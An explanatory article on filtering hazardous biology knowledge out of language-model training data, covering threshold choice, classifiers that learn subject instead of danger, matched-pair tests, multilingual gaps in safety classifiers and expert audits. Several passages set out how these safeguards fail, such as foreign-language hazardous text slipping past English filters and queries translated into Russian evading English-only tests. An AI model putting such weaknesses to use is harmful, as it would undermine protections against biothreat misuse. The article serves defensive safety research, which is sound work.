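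The drawback is that any hazardous documents the classifier missed are in the same pool as the replacements. The classifier cleared 4.40% of annealing documents and removed 4.96%. If all the replacements came from the annealing data, each cleared document would appear an average of

(4.40 + 4.96) / 4.40 ≈ 2.1

times, and so would each hazardous one among them. Biology text that neither tool flagged would be a safer replacement, although it would contain less about the subjects nearest the boundary.

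O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the annealing data, using two sets of WMDP biology papers rewritten by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One version changed names and numbers to create errors that a non-expert would find plausible. The other replaced the dangerous material with garbled school-level cell biology. Neither clearly improved on filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on proxy knowledge. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess multiple-choice answers.

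With token-level filters, the developer either leaves each filtered token in the model's input but excludes it from the loss, as in Rathi and Radford's loss masking, or replaces it with a placeholder. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about the medical words in its input. In the largest models, an attacker needed about four times as much medical text to undo the placeholder method as to undo masking.

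### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A threshold implies a judgement about how much harmless text the developer would give up to remove one hazardous document. Let *M* be the cost of missing a hazardous document, *L* the cost of losing a harmless one, and *p* the probability that a given document is hazardous. Keeping the document has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. The developer should remove it if

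p > L / (L + M)

If missing a hazardous document is as bad as removing a harmless one, the right threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 94 times as bad, the right threshold is about 0.0105, which is what O'Brien and colleagues chose.

This reading assumes that a score of 0.0105 means a 1.05% chance that a document is hazardous. That is unlikely, because 34% of the classifier's training documents were labelled hazardous, compared with about 11% of flagged web documents. If the two sets differed only in that proportion, a score of 0.0105 would mean a chance of about 0.26%, and the threshold would imply that a miss is nearly 400 times as bad as a false positive. A score of 0.5 would mean a chance of about 20%, so even the "extra weak" filter would imply that a miss is four times as bad.

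A developer can choose between two thresholds without interpreting the scores by having experts read a sample of the documents that fall between them. Suppose the experts read 200 of the 2.6 million annealing documents between 0.0105 and 0.5, and find 4 hazardous. At that rate, moving to the lower threshold removes 49 harmless documents for each hazardous one, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false positive. With only 4 hazardous documents in the sample, the true ratio could be from about 20 to 180, so a developer whose own limit on the ratio is close to these numbers would need to have more documents read.

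However, the effect of removing a document depends on what else is in the corpus. Removing 50 of 100 copies of a dangerous protocol may make little difference to what the model learns, while removing the last few may matter a lot. Losing one of 1,000 articles about measles does almost no harm, but losing the only clear explanation of a rare disease does more. Counting documents doesn't measure these effects, but training small models at several thresholds can, at least for abilities that small models have. Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed, and measured each model's loss on medical and biological text.

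A single threshold may not suit the whole corpus either. A developer could require a higher score to remove a StackExchange document than a scientific paper, because most of the StackExchange removals seem to have been mistakes. If the hazard definition stated how many harmless documents the developer would give up to remove one hazardous document, the engineers could set each threshold to match. Otherwise, whoever picks the threshold decides how much the definition covers.

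## Testing whether the filter has learned the subject or the danger

A threshold is only useful if the score measures danger. Hazard definitions are usually about uplift, but the labels and words that are easiest to collect indicate a text's subject. A classifier built from them can give high scores to an entire field, such as virology, and the developer may not notice because the hazardous documents score high too.

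O'Brien and colleagues used performance on WMDP as their target. They didn't try to settle where the boundary should be, and they write that a developer would have to define it carefully in practice. Their filter therefore shows what filtering by subject removes, but it isn't a fair test of how closely a filter could follow a definition based on uplift.

### Twelve removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues printed twelve documents that their two-stage filter had removed from the annealing data, two chosen at random from each of six of its sources. The table groups them by subject.

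| Subject | Removed documents |
|---|---|
| Biology or medicine | A review of whether microbes contribute to Crohn's disease |
| | A study of small RNA molecules in hepatitis B patients |
| | A report on immune cells that attack transplanted lungs |
| | An encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics |
| | A question about sequencing RNA from single cells |
| | A summary exercise about the deadliest viruses |
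| | An answer about protein levels in prostate cancer |
| | An answer about improving the antibiotic amoxicillin |
| Something else, with mentions of COVID-19 | An entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short |
| | A news story on oil prices |
| Neither | A question about protecting C# code from reverse engineering |
| | A translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring |

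None of the twelve gives steps for making, altering or spreading a pathogen. The exercise about deadly viruses names smallpox and Marburg but only discusses how many people such viruses kill. The amoxicillin answer lists general ways to make the drug work against resistant bacteria. It isn't clear how the C# question reached the classifier, because it would first have had to match two terms on the biology blocklist.

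The sample is too small to show how often the filter was wrong. If one in five removed documents were hazardous, twelve random ones would all be harmless about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The sample also gives each source equal weight, although the vast majority of removed documents were scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates" and expect more precise filters to be possible.

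They may even be undercounting the false positives. They class discussions of drugs and antimicrobial resistance in the encyclopaedia entries as likely proxy knowledge, so they would count the removal of the entry on combining antibiotics as correct, though it would be a mistake under a definition based on uplift. Reviewers who judge removed documents by subject will approve of a filter that selects documents by subject.

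### How a classifier learns a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a model gets its training examples right by using a feature that usually accompanies the correct answer but isn't the reason for it. The subject is an easy shortcut for a hazard filter. For example, words about viruses appear throughout a virology paper, while the dangerous detail may take up only a few sentences.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 documents. The 300 hazardous ones are all about dangerous viruses, but only 30 of the 700 harmless ones are. A classifier that flags every document about those viruses is right 970 times out of 1,000, and its precision is 91% (300 out of 330). Learning which of these documents are dangerous would correct only the remaining 30 errors. The full corpus might contain 1,000 documents about those viruses, of which 20 are hazardous, and the same classifier's precision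 there would be 2%. A test set with the same mix as the training data would not reveal the problem, because precision on it would still be 91%.

Adding more harmless documents about viruses to the seeds makes the subject a less useful shortcut for the classifier, but only if the labels mark danger. The WMDP labels don't, so a classifier that flags everything on the forget papers' subject may have learned its labels correctly. Experts can check for this by relabeling a sample of the seeds under the hazard definition. If their labels differ from the originals, the developer needs better labels. If the labels match but the classifier still flags harmless virology, the developer needs to add more harmless virology documents to the seeds.

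### The same problem in toxicity filters

Filters for toxic language have a similar problem, because the words for a group of people appear both in abuse aimed at that group and in ordinary writing by or about it. O'Brien and colleagues cite several 2021 papers on cultural bias in content filters, including *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu and colleagues, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl and colleagues.

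Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters, including the C4 word list. They used five samples of about 100,000 English web pages. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. The table shows the share of mentions that each of the five filters aimed at harmful language would remove.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
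|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective (classifier) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Four of the five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The fifth, Perspective, removed mentions of post-colonial women and men at the same rate, which contradicts Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that these filters always remove mentions of women at a higher rate. The other two filters in the comparison selected text for quality, and they removed more mentions of men.

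These rates don't show how many removals were mistakes, because the researchers didn't judge whether each removed sentence was harmful. Some of the gap comes from subject matter. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it wasn't in the top five for Western women in the unfiltered samples. A developer might have wanted to remove some of those sentences. Other matches were clearly too broad, such as "married to", which was one of the five most frequent matches for the hate speech list.

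The classifiers also often flagged different sentences as toxic. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, so it doesn't measure how much text *by* minorities the filters removed.

A developer could use the same method on a hazard filter by looking up diseases instead of people. If the filter removed 60% of documents that mention hepatitis B but only 5% of those that mention diabetes, and experts expected few hazardous documents in either group, the filter would probably be responding to the subject rather than the danger. As with the toxicity filters, the rates would show where to look, but someone would still have to check whether the removals were wrong.

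### Testing with matched pairs

A more direct test uses pairs of texts that differ only in subject or only in how much operational detail they contain.

To illustrate the method with a harmless subject, suppose the definition covers "steps that a reader could follow to make cheese". The scores below are invented.

| Text | Under the definition | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm the milk to 32°C, stir in the culture, wait 45 minutes and add the rennet." | Remove | 0.91 | 0.88 |
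| "Cheesemakers add a bacterial culture and rennet to warm milk, which sets into curd." | Keep | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| "Warm the water to 35°C, stir in the yeast, wait 10 minutes and add the flour." | Keep | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "Bakers add yeast to their dough, which makes it rise." | Keep | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The two cheese texts share a subject, but only one gives usable steps. Filter X's score falls by just 0.07 between them, but by 0.84 between the cheese recipe and the equally detailed bread recipe, so it has learned to recognise cheese. Filter Y's score falls by 0.76 when the steps are missing and by 0.73 when the subject changes, so it responds to both parts of the definition.

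The developer should compare scores as well as decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, filter Y makes no mistakes on these texts, but at 0.0105, the threshold that O'Brien and colleagues used, both filters would remove all four. Raising the threshold would fix this for filter Y, but filter X would need retraining because no threshold separates its scores for the two cheese texts by a comfortable margin. The oil-price story's score would also help explain why it was removed. A score just above 0.0105 would mean that the threshold was mostly responsible, while a score near 1 would mean that the classifier had learned something wrong.

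With more pairs, the developer can count how often the filter gets both texts right. Suppose there are 100 pairs like the two cheese texts, and a filter removes 96 of the recipes and 88 of the general descriptions. Its recall is high, at 96%, but it kept only 12 of the harmless texts, so it got both texts right in at most 12 pairs. Tossing a coin for each text would get both right in about 25 pairs.

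For a real hazard, the developer can make pairs without writing anything dangerous. An expert takes a document from the hazardous seeds, deletes the steps and quantities, and checks that what remains is harmless. The expert should then replace the deleted material with ordinary text on the same subject, or a filter that responds to length could pass the test.

Pairs that change the subject are harder to make. Replacing a pathogen's name with that of a harmless organism isn't enough, since the steps might still work for the original pathogen. A real, similarly detailed protocol for a harmless organism is better. The developer can also rewrite a hazardous document in everyday words, keeping the steps, to test whether the filter depends on technical vocabulary. The filter should remove both versions.

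The results help explain why the filter makes each kind of mistake, but they don't measure how often it does so on the corpus, because the developer chooses the pairs.

### When harmless text builds a dangerous ability

A filter could pass all these tests and still keep text that helps a model become dangerous. Rathi and Radford point out that a developer wants to remove text that builds an unwanted capability, but their classifier looks for text that contains related knowledge. Some text improves a capability without containing that knowledge, and the classifier may miss it because its influence is hard to trace.

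A guide to keeping cell cultures free of contamination may contain nothing about pathogens, but a model trained on it could still help a novice with laboratory work that often goes wrong. The guide is equally useful to students and vaccine researchers, so any filter that removed it would also remove instruction in ordinary laboratory skills.

Rathi and Radford also mention that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short French phrases in a few of its English training documents. This shows how little text a model may need, but the phrases were still French, so an accurate token filter could have found them. Text that builds a capability without containing the knowledge is harder to filter, because better recognition of the knowledge wouldn't find it. They suggest data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to what a model can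 do, as a possible approach for future work.

The gap seems to have been small in the paper's experiments, since the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. But those questions can be answered largely by recalling facts, so they are less likely to reveal practical skills that a model learned from other text.

Image generators provide a more direct test. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to produce unsafe images, and used an automatic judge to classify the results.

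| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| AI-generated, 1.2% labelled unsafe | 20.6% |
| AI-generated, none labelled unsafe by the main judge | 16.6% |
| AI-generated, none labelled unsafe by any of four judges | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none labelled unsafe by the main judge | 23.1% |

Removing every image labelled unsafe therefore left most of the problem. On ordinary prompts, only about 1% of outputs were unsafe, with or without filtering. Fine-tuning can also bring back the ability to produce unsafe images. When the researchers fine-tuned the model in the second row on a small collection of attractive images, all of which the four judges called safe, its rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest the fine-tuning made the model better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

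Friedrich and colleagues considered whether the filter had missed some unsafe images, but thought there were far too few to explain the results. The other three judges mostly agreed that an image was unsafe for only 1.0% of the collection in the second row. That 1.0% could still explain part of the results. Removing the original 1.2% lowered unsafe outputs by about 4 points, so removing another 1.0% could plausibly account for the further 3-point fall with the stricter filter.

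Another part comes from the text encoder, a separately trained component that interprets the prompts. With an encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts, the figure fell to 9.6%. The researchers attribute much of the rest to the model's ability to combine elements of safe images into unsafe ones, though they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some of the remaining outputs as unsafe, since the four judges' figures for the same model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

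Technical knowledge may be harder to assemble in this way. A model that can draw a person and a knife can probably draw a stabbing, but general information about cells and viruses doesn't supply the missing step in a protocol. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. The image results partly fit this distinction. Nudity and sexual content, which depend on having seen specific things, rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship.

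### The case for removing a whole field

A filter that removes most of a subject has some advantages over one that follows the definition closely. It catches hazardous documents that a more selective filter would miss, and the extra false positives may be worth it if missing a hazard does much more damage than losing a biology paper. It also removes some of the background knowledge that makes a protocol usable, including text that builds a capability but isn't dangerous by itself.

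The developer can also restore the filtered-out knowledge for some users. Filtered models can still use information in a prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use research. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. Their experiments indicate that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the removed text instead of starting again. Both schemes would reduce the harm from false positives, but unapproved researchers would still have the weaker model.

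The main empirical argument for broad filtering is that it seems to do little harm. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on four general benchmarks, but those benchmarks could hardly have detected the loss of knowledge in a specialist field.

Three of the four test everyday physical reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage, and choosing how an ordinary situation continues. None of these needs any virology. The fourth, MMLU, covers 57 topics, only one of which is virology. Suppose a filter lowered the virology score by 20 points and changed nothing else. If every topic counted equally, the MMLU score would fall by

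20 / 57 ≈ 0.35

points, and the average of the four benchmarks by about 0.09. The filtered models' averages differed from one another by more than 2 points, so nobody would notice.

O'Brien and colleagues reported a separate score for harmless biology, but it covered only high-school and college topics. A model can learn those topics from the many documents the filter keeps, but it may not be able to learn specialist facts that way.

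Other experiments suggest that the damage is greatest near the boundary of what is removed. Rathi and Radford found that their token filters for medicine slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. Li and colleagues studied unlearning, which works differently from filtering, but their virology exam shows that a narrow test can detect damage that a broad average would miss.

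Lower WMDP scores may themselves reflect a loss of useful knowledge in specialist fields. One example question in O'Brien and colleagues' paper is about which viral vector can carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapy researcher would want a model to answer this correctly. A developer trying to remove biothreat knowledge counts a lower score on such questions as a success, even though the model has become less useful to the researcher.

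To measure the loss separately, experts could write questions about the fields that the filter removes most often, such as hepatitis treatment, vaccine safety, antibiotic resistance and transplant immunology. They would check that each answer is harmless under the hazard definition, then compare the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model. The test would need many questions. If both models score around 50% on 200 questions, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5 points, so a fall of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Comparing the models' answers question by question would usually reduce this error further.

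The test can also only detect a loss of knowledge that the unfiltered model has. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their models passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and they describe these models as weaker than other open models of similar size. If the unfiltered model never learned how doctors treat hepatitis B, it would score the same on that topic as the filtered model. The developer would therefore have to run the specialist test on larger models, where the loss could first appear.

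## Checking coverage of languages other than English

A filter that removes a protocol in English may keep the same protocol in Russian. It may also remove harmless French text because it wasn't trained to recognize it. Hazard definitions usually cover knowledge in any language, so both are errors, and tests on English documents won't reveal them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a multilingual safety classifier, argues that good results on English benchmarks can't certify that a classifier's boundary carries over to other languages.

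### How each tool fails

The published terms in O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist are English words, Latin scientific names and laboratory codes. A Spanish paper would match some of them, since *Aedes albopictus* is the same in both languages. A German paper on "Filoviren" would not match "filoviruses", and a Russian paper would also use a different alphabet.

Translating the keyword list only partly extends the filter to other languages, because many languages change the endings of words. The Russian word for "virus" has ten different forms. A search for the part that stays the same would find all ten, but phrases on the list such as "inactivated vaccine" are harder to match because Russian changes the endings of both words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a program that relies on spaces to find whole words won't work on them.

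Suppose a hazardous document contains six different terms from a translated list, and the list has the right form of each with a probability of 30%. If the matches are independent, the chance of finding at least two is

1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.58

or 58%. If the list had the right form 90% of the time, the filter would almost certainly flag the document. Some matches are also accidental. In lower case, the abbreviation for Middle East respiratory syndrome is "mers", which is French for "seas".

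A classifier trained on English also scores texts in other languages, but those scores may be meaningless. In the fastText formula given earlier, a document containing only unknown words averages 0 and scores 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 would keep every such document, while one with a threshold of 0.0105 would remove them all. An encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments from its vocabulary, so its score can depend on fragments that happen to resemble English or Latin terms.

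A model grader can usually read many languages, but it reads those that were rare in its training data less well. In those languages, it may overlook a negation or fail to recognise a technical term, and it will probably still return a confident grade.

### The translation exercise that the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues used an English web corpus and trained their classifier only on English. But about 28.6 million of their 89 million annealing documents came from FLAN, a collection of instruction exercises that includes many translation tasks. The drought-monitoring exercise mentioned earlier is one of those tasks. It has three English sentences with French translations, one about drought monitoring, one about vector graphics and one about the source of a United Nations document.

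The researchers suspect that translation tasks caused false positives in FLAN because the classifier had learned only from English text. This is plausible, but half of the removed exercise is in English, and the very low threshold could also explain the removal. Scoring the English and French halves separately would help show which explanation is right. If only the French half scored above the threshold, the language would be the likely cause.

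Nobody has reported the opposite error for this filter, but a hazardous French document could easily have passed the blocklist and never reached the classifier.

### Why gaps matter for a model used in English

An English corpus usually contains some text in other languages, because language detectors make mistakes and English pages quote foreign sources. If only one in 200 of O'Brien and colleagues' 410 million pretraining documents were mainly in another language, that would be about 2 million documents.

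A model can learn some of a language from even a few phrases, as Rathi and Radford's example of GPT-2's French shows, but that doesn't mean a fact in its French training data will appear in an English answer. Such transfer is plausible, because the model uses the same weights for all its languages. It is probably less reliable for an obscure fact that appears in one document than for common knowledge that appears in many.

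A filter that misses hazardous text in other languages is a problem even if the facts a model learns in those languages don't transfer to English at all. Someone who speaks only English can translate a question into Russian, ask the model, and translate the answer back. An English test such as WMDP would not detect knowledge that the model can use only in Russian. A developer could ask the model the same questions in Russian, along with harmless biology questions to check that it knows enough Russian to answer.

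### What multilingual safety tests have found

The best evidence on classifiers comes from chat moderation. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier of the same name on 17 languages and compared it with existing ones. The table shows the percentage of toxic texts each classifier caught in four of the paper's test collections.

| Classifier | English | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Thai |
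|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 94 | 74 | 1 | 9 |
| MD Judge | 68 | 57 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 | 54 | 10 | 12 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 80 | 87 | 63 | 67 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) | 85 | 84 | 65 | 46 |

DuoGuard and MD Judge caught most of the English texts and almost none of the Ukrainian and Thai ones. A developer can't rely on a classifier's list of supported languages. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety classifiers for Polish, lists Thai among the eight languages that the Llama Guard models support. PolyGuard did better on Ukrainian, which was not among its 17 languages, than on Thai, which was. Its training in Russian, Polish and Czech may have helped, or its base model may already have had some ability in Ukrainian.

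Each column uses a different collection of texts, so some of the differences between columns have nothing to do with language. For instance, Llama Guard 3 caught more Portuguese than English texts. The table also leaves out false positives.

Translating one set of texts gives a fairer comparison. Kumar and colleagues did this with the moderation test set that Markov and colleagues released. F1 fell from 0.71 in English to 0.49 in translation for DuoGuard, from 0.80 to 0.61 for MD Judge, from 0.79 to 0.74 for Llama Guard 3 and from 0.74 to 0.70 for PolyGuard. These drops are much smaller than you would expect from the table, but the translated scores are averages across languages, so a model could still score very poorly in one of them.

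Small models seem to lose more. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) gives results for two sizes of Llama Guard 3 on 100 simple harmful requests in six languages. The published scores match F1 values for a test with no harmless examples, so they can be converted into the number of requests caught:

| Model | English | French | Hindi | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali |
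|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 98 | 88 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 61 |
| 8 billion parameters | 98 | 94 | 93 | 90 | 90 | 91 |

The two models are equally good in English, but the smaller one misses 39 of the Bengali requests and the larger one only 9. A developer who chooses the smallest classifier that works in English, as seems sensible for a large corpus, could lose a lot of recall in other languages.

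Results are worst for languages with little online text. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests in ten African languages, including Hausa, Wolof and Zulu. Nearly half of the specialised safety classifiers had an F1 of 53.1% or less. About half of the requests were harmless by design, so random guessing would score about 50%. Larger classifiers weren't always better, since the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter version.

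Another difficulty with model graders is that the developer has to choose a language for the rubric. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this on conversations based on questions from experts in six African countries. Language models wrote a policy for each question and conversations that followed or broke it, and Google Translate turned them into ten African languages. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

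| Model | All in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |

All four models lost more than ten points when only the conversation was in an African language. Three of them scored even lower when the policy was in an African language too, so a developer should probably keep the rubric in English unless a test shows otherwise. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label web documents, and testing it only in English would not have revealed the drop.

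The figures may understate the problem. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to discard poor translations, which removed one language, Tumbuka, entirely and left the conversations that Google Translate translated best.

A model made for a language can still grade text in that language poorly. *SalamahBench* (2026) tested three Arabic language models on sorting chatbot answers into four safety classes. One, Karnak, agreed with the human labels on only 57.5% to 62.1% of answers, depending on which chatbot wrote them.

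Large gaps in performance between English and other languages aren't inevitable, at least where developers have suitable training data. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes separate classifiers for English and ten Indian languages, each trained on the same kinds of data. Their accuracy on users' requests ranged only from 86.4% in English to 83.6% in Tamil. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, found that models' safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English.

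### From chat messages to scientific papers

These tests mostly use short requests and insults, while a hazard filter has to judge long technical documents. Scientific writing may be easier to judge in one respect, because papers in many languages contain English abbreviations, product names and Latin species names. Kumar and colleagues found that MD Judge had an F1 of 83% on a set of English texts, 43% on translations of them and 74% on versions that mixed English with another language. A paper with English terms in its methods section might similarly be easier to catch than a forum post written entirely in Thai.

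The meaning of "hazardous" should also vary less between countries for technical knowledge than for speech. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings and generated test requests directly in each language. On requests disguised as professional enquiries, PolyGuard caught 21% of the harmful ones and an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 3%. These classifiers hadn't seen the local rules, and the test included English. When gpt-oss-safeguard-20b received the relevant rule with each request, it caught 72%. Much of the failure was therefore probably due to a mismatch between the classifiers' definitions of harm and the local rules, which matters less for a filter for steps to grow a virus.

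Scientific text is harder to classify in other respects. Specialist terms are rare even in English, and a classifier may have seen them only a few times in another language, if at all. Long documents also give it more chances to make a mistake.

The languages that matter most for a hazard filter may be different too. Many virology papers are written in Chinese, Russian, Japanese, French, German, Spanish or Portuguese, but few are in Wolof. A moderate loss of recall in Chinese could therefore leave more dangerous text in the corpus than a complete failure in a language with almost no scientific literature. Low-resource languages still need checking if the developer plans to translate documents into them to create more training data.

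### Comparing the remedies

Translating everything into English lets the developer keep one definition, one set of seeds and one classifier. The main drawback is the extra computation. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so translating with NLLB-3.3B, an open model with 3.3 billion parameters, takes roughly eight times as much computation as classifying the same text with ModernBERT-large. Translating O'Brien and colleagues' whole pretraining corpus would have taken about a tenth of the computation they used to train their main model.

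Translation quality also depends heavily on the model, the language and the type of text. When Kumar and colleagues translated 1,725 English prompts into Hindi with TowerInstruct, GPT-4o rated only 7 entirely correct, because TowerInstruct doesn't support Hindi. NLLB-3.3B got 1,470 right. In Abdullahi and colleagues' Igbo data, conversations averaged a quality score of 92%, but formal policies averaged only 43%. Scientific protocols may be closer to the policies. Translating into English is often easier than translating out of it, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a filter, but a mistranslated quantity or omitted step could still change a document's label.

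A filter built on a multilingual encoder can run without translating the text first. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages into clusters and chooses one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in total. It then translates the training data into those 13 languages and uses it to train XLM-R, an existing multilingual encoder. The method depends on the encoder applying what it learns in one language to others in the same cluster. This takes much less work than collecting seeds in 100 languages, but the developer would still have to test the filter on the languages that had no training data.

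Translated seeds can keep their labels fairly well. Kumar and colleagues had people label 50 texts in each of 16 languages, and the majority labels for the originals and translations agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. The lowest was 0.76, for Japanese. A classifier trained on translated seeds may still learn the style of translated text. On a test made of translations, a PolyGuard model trained only on translations had an F1 of 85%, compared with 65% for one trained only on real conversations between people and chatbots. On a separate group of collections, most of which weren't translations, the model trained on real conversations had slightly higher recall, 82% compared with 80%. The two training sets also differed in subject and size, so style may not be the only reason for these differences.

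For the languages with the most scientific text, it is worth collecting seed documents originally written in those languages and using translations to fill the gaps. If every Russian seed were a translated hazardous paper, the classifier could learn to flag any Russian text, so each language needs harmless seeds too.

Setting a separate threshold for each language takes very little work once there are labelled documents in that language. Suppose hazardous documents score above 0.6 in English and above 0.2 in Portuguese, while harmless ones score below 0.1 in both. A threshold of 0.4 would miss many hazardous documents in Portuguese, and lowering it to 0.15 for Portuguese would catch them all. But if hazardous and harmless Thai documents both score between 0.3 and 0.6, no threshold can separate them, and the classifier needs better training.

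The last option is to leave out languages that the developer can't check. Kumar and colleagues did this with PolyGuard, limiting it to 17 languages because they lacked models good enough to extend their method to low-resource ones. Leaving a language out of a training corpus does much more harm, since the finished model may be nearly useless to people who speak it. A compromise is to keep only sources in that language that are unlikely to contain hazardous protocols, such as fiction, news and parliamentary records. Exclusion reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because language detection will miss some documents and passages.

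These remedies work best together. For a corpus with a lot of Chinese and Russian, a developer might train a multilingual encoder on native and translated seeds, set a threshold for each language, and translate only the borderline documents for a slower English grader.

### Estimating recall for each language

A developer can measure recall separately for each important language:

1. Count the tokens in each language, by source. Give priority to languages with many scientific papers, theses, patents or manuals, even if they make up a small share of the corpus.
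2. Take hazardous documents from the English test set and have bilingual scientists translate them. Comparing the filter's decisions on the two versions shows how much recall it loses from language alone.
3. Have scientists who read the language search technical sources for hazardous documents originally written in it, including among text that the filter kept.
4. Run the whole pipeline on both sets, starting with the blocklist. Testing only the classifier would hide documents that never reach it.
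5. Report recall for each language and each set separately, with the number of documents tested.

The people who label the documents need to read them in the original language. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports that labels from Qwen Guard, a safety model, matched human labels on all 50 Korean responses but only 35 of 50 Swahili responses. The annotators read the Swahili responses in Korean translation, so translation errors could explain some of the disagreements.

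If a filter catches all 30 hazardous documents in a test, that is reasonable evidence that its recall is above 90%, provided the documents resemble the hazardous ones in the corpus. A filter with a true recall of 90% would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). But a test this small can't show that recall is 99%.

A single figure for all languages can also be misleading. In this invented example, the filter has an overall recall of 90%:

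| Language | Hazardous documents | Recall | Documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |
| Russian | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |
| Total | 11,000 | 90% | 1,100 |

Russian accounts for only a tenth of the hazardous documents but more than half of those the filter misses. Improving recall in English from 95% to 97% would catch another 200 documents, while raising it in Russian from 40% to 80% would catch 400.

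False positives are easier to check because a lot of harmless text already exists in several languages. The United Nations, for example, publishes many of its documents in six official languages. A developer can run the filter on each version and look for different decisions. If the filter keeps the English version of a drought report but removes the French one, at least one decision is wrong, and a reviewer can find the mistake without any training in virology.

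## Measuring errors in the text removed and the text kept

To find out how a filter handles the real corpus, experts have to read samples of the text it removed and the text it kept, because a test set contains only documents that the filter's developer collected. A few hundred removed documents are enough to estimate precision. Recall is much harder to estimate, because any hazardous documents the filter missed are scattered among hundreds of millions of harmless ones.

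### Drawing and labelling the samples

An audit can follow these steps:

1. Run the whole pipeline on the corpus and record its decision and score for each document.
2. Draw one random sample from the removed documents and another from the kept ones.
3. Mix the samples together and hide the scores and decisions.
4. Have experts label each document as hazardous or harmless under the hazard definition, not the labelling guide, which may contain mistakes of its own.
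5. Scale the results up to the full amount of removed and kept text.

The filter's decision should be hidden from reviewers because knowing it may bias their judgement. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a blind audit of a classifier that sorts security incidents into categories. Reviewers checked 323 of its decisions to measure precision and labelled 1,200 incidents to measure recall. Precision ranged from 93% in one category to 13% in another, so a filter's developer should report precision separately for each source or type of hazard.

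The reviewers also need to know the field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* required its technical experts to have an advanced or completed PhD in the relevant field, specific weapons expertise or, for nuclear and radiological subjects, decades of work at a reactor. It recruited 12 such experts for biology. If 12 people split 3,000 documents and spent five minutes on each document, they would each need about 21 hours.

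The calculation for the last step comes from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), which studies searches for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Multiplying the number of removed documents by the hazardous share of the removed sample estimates how many hazardous documents the filter removed. The same calculation for the kept documents estimates how many it missed. Recall is the first estimate divided by the sum of the two.

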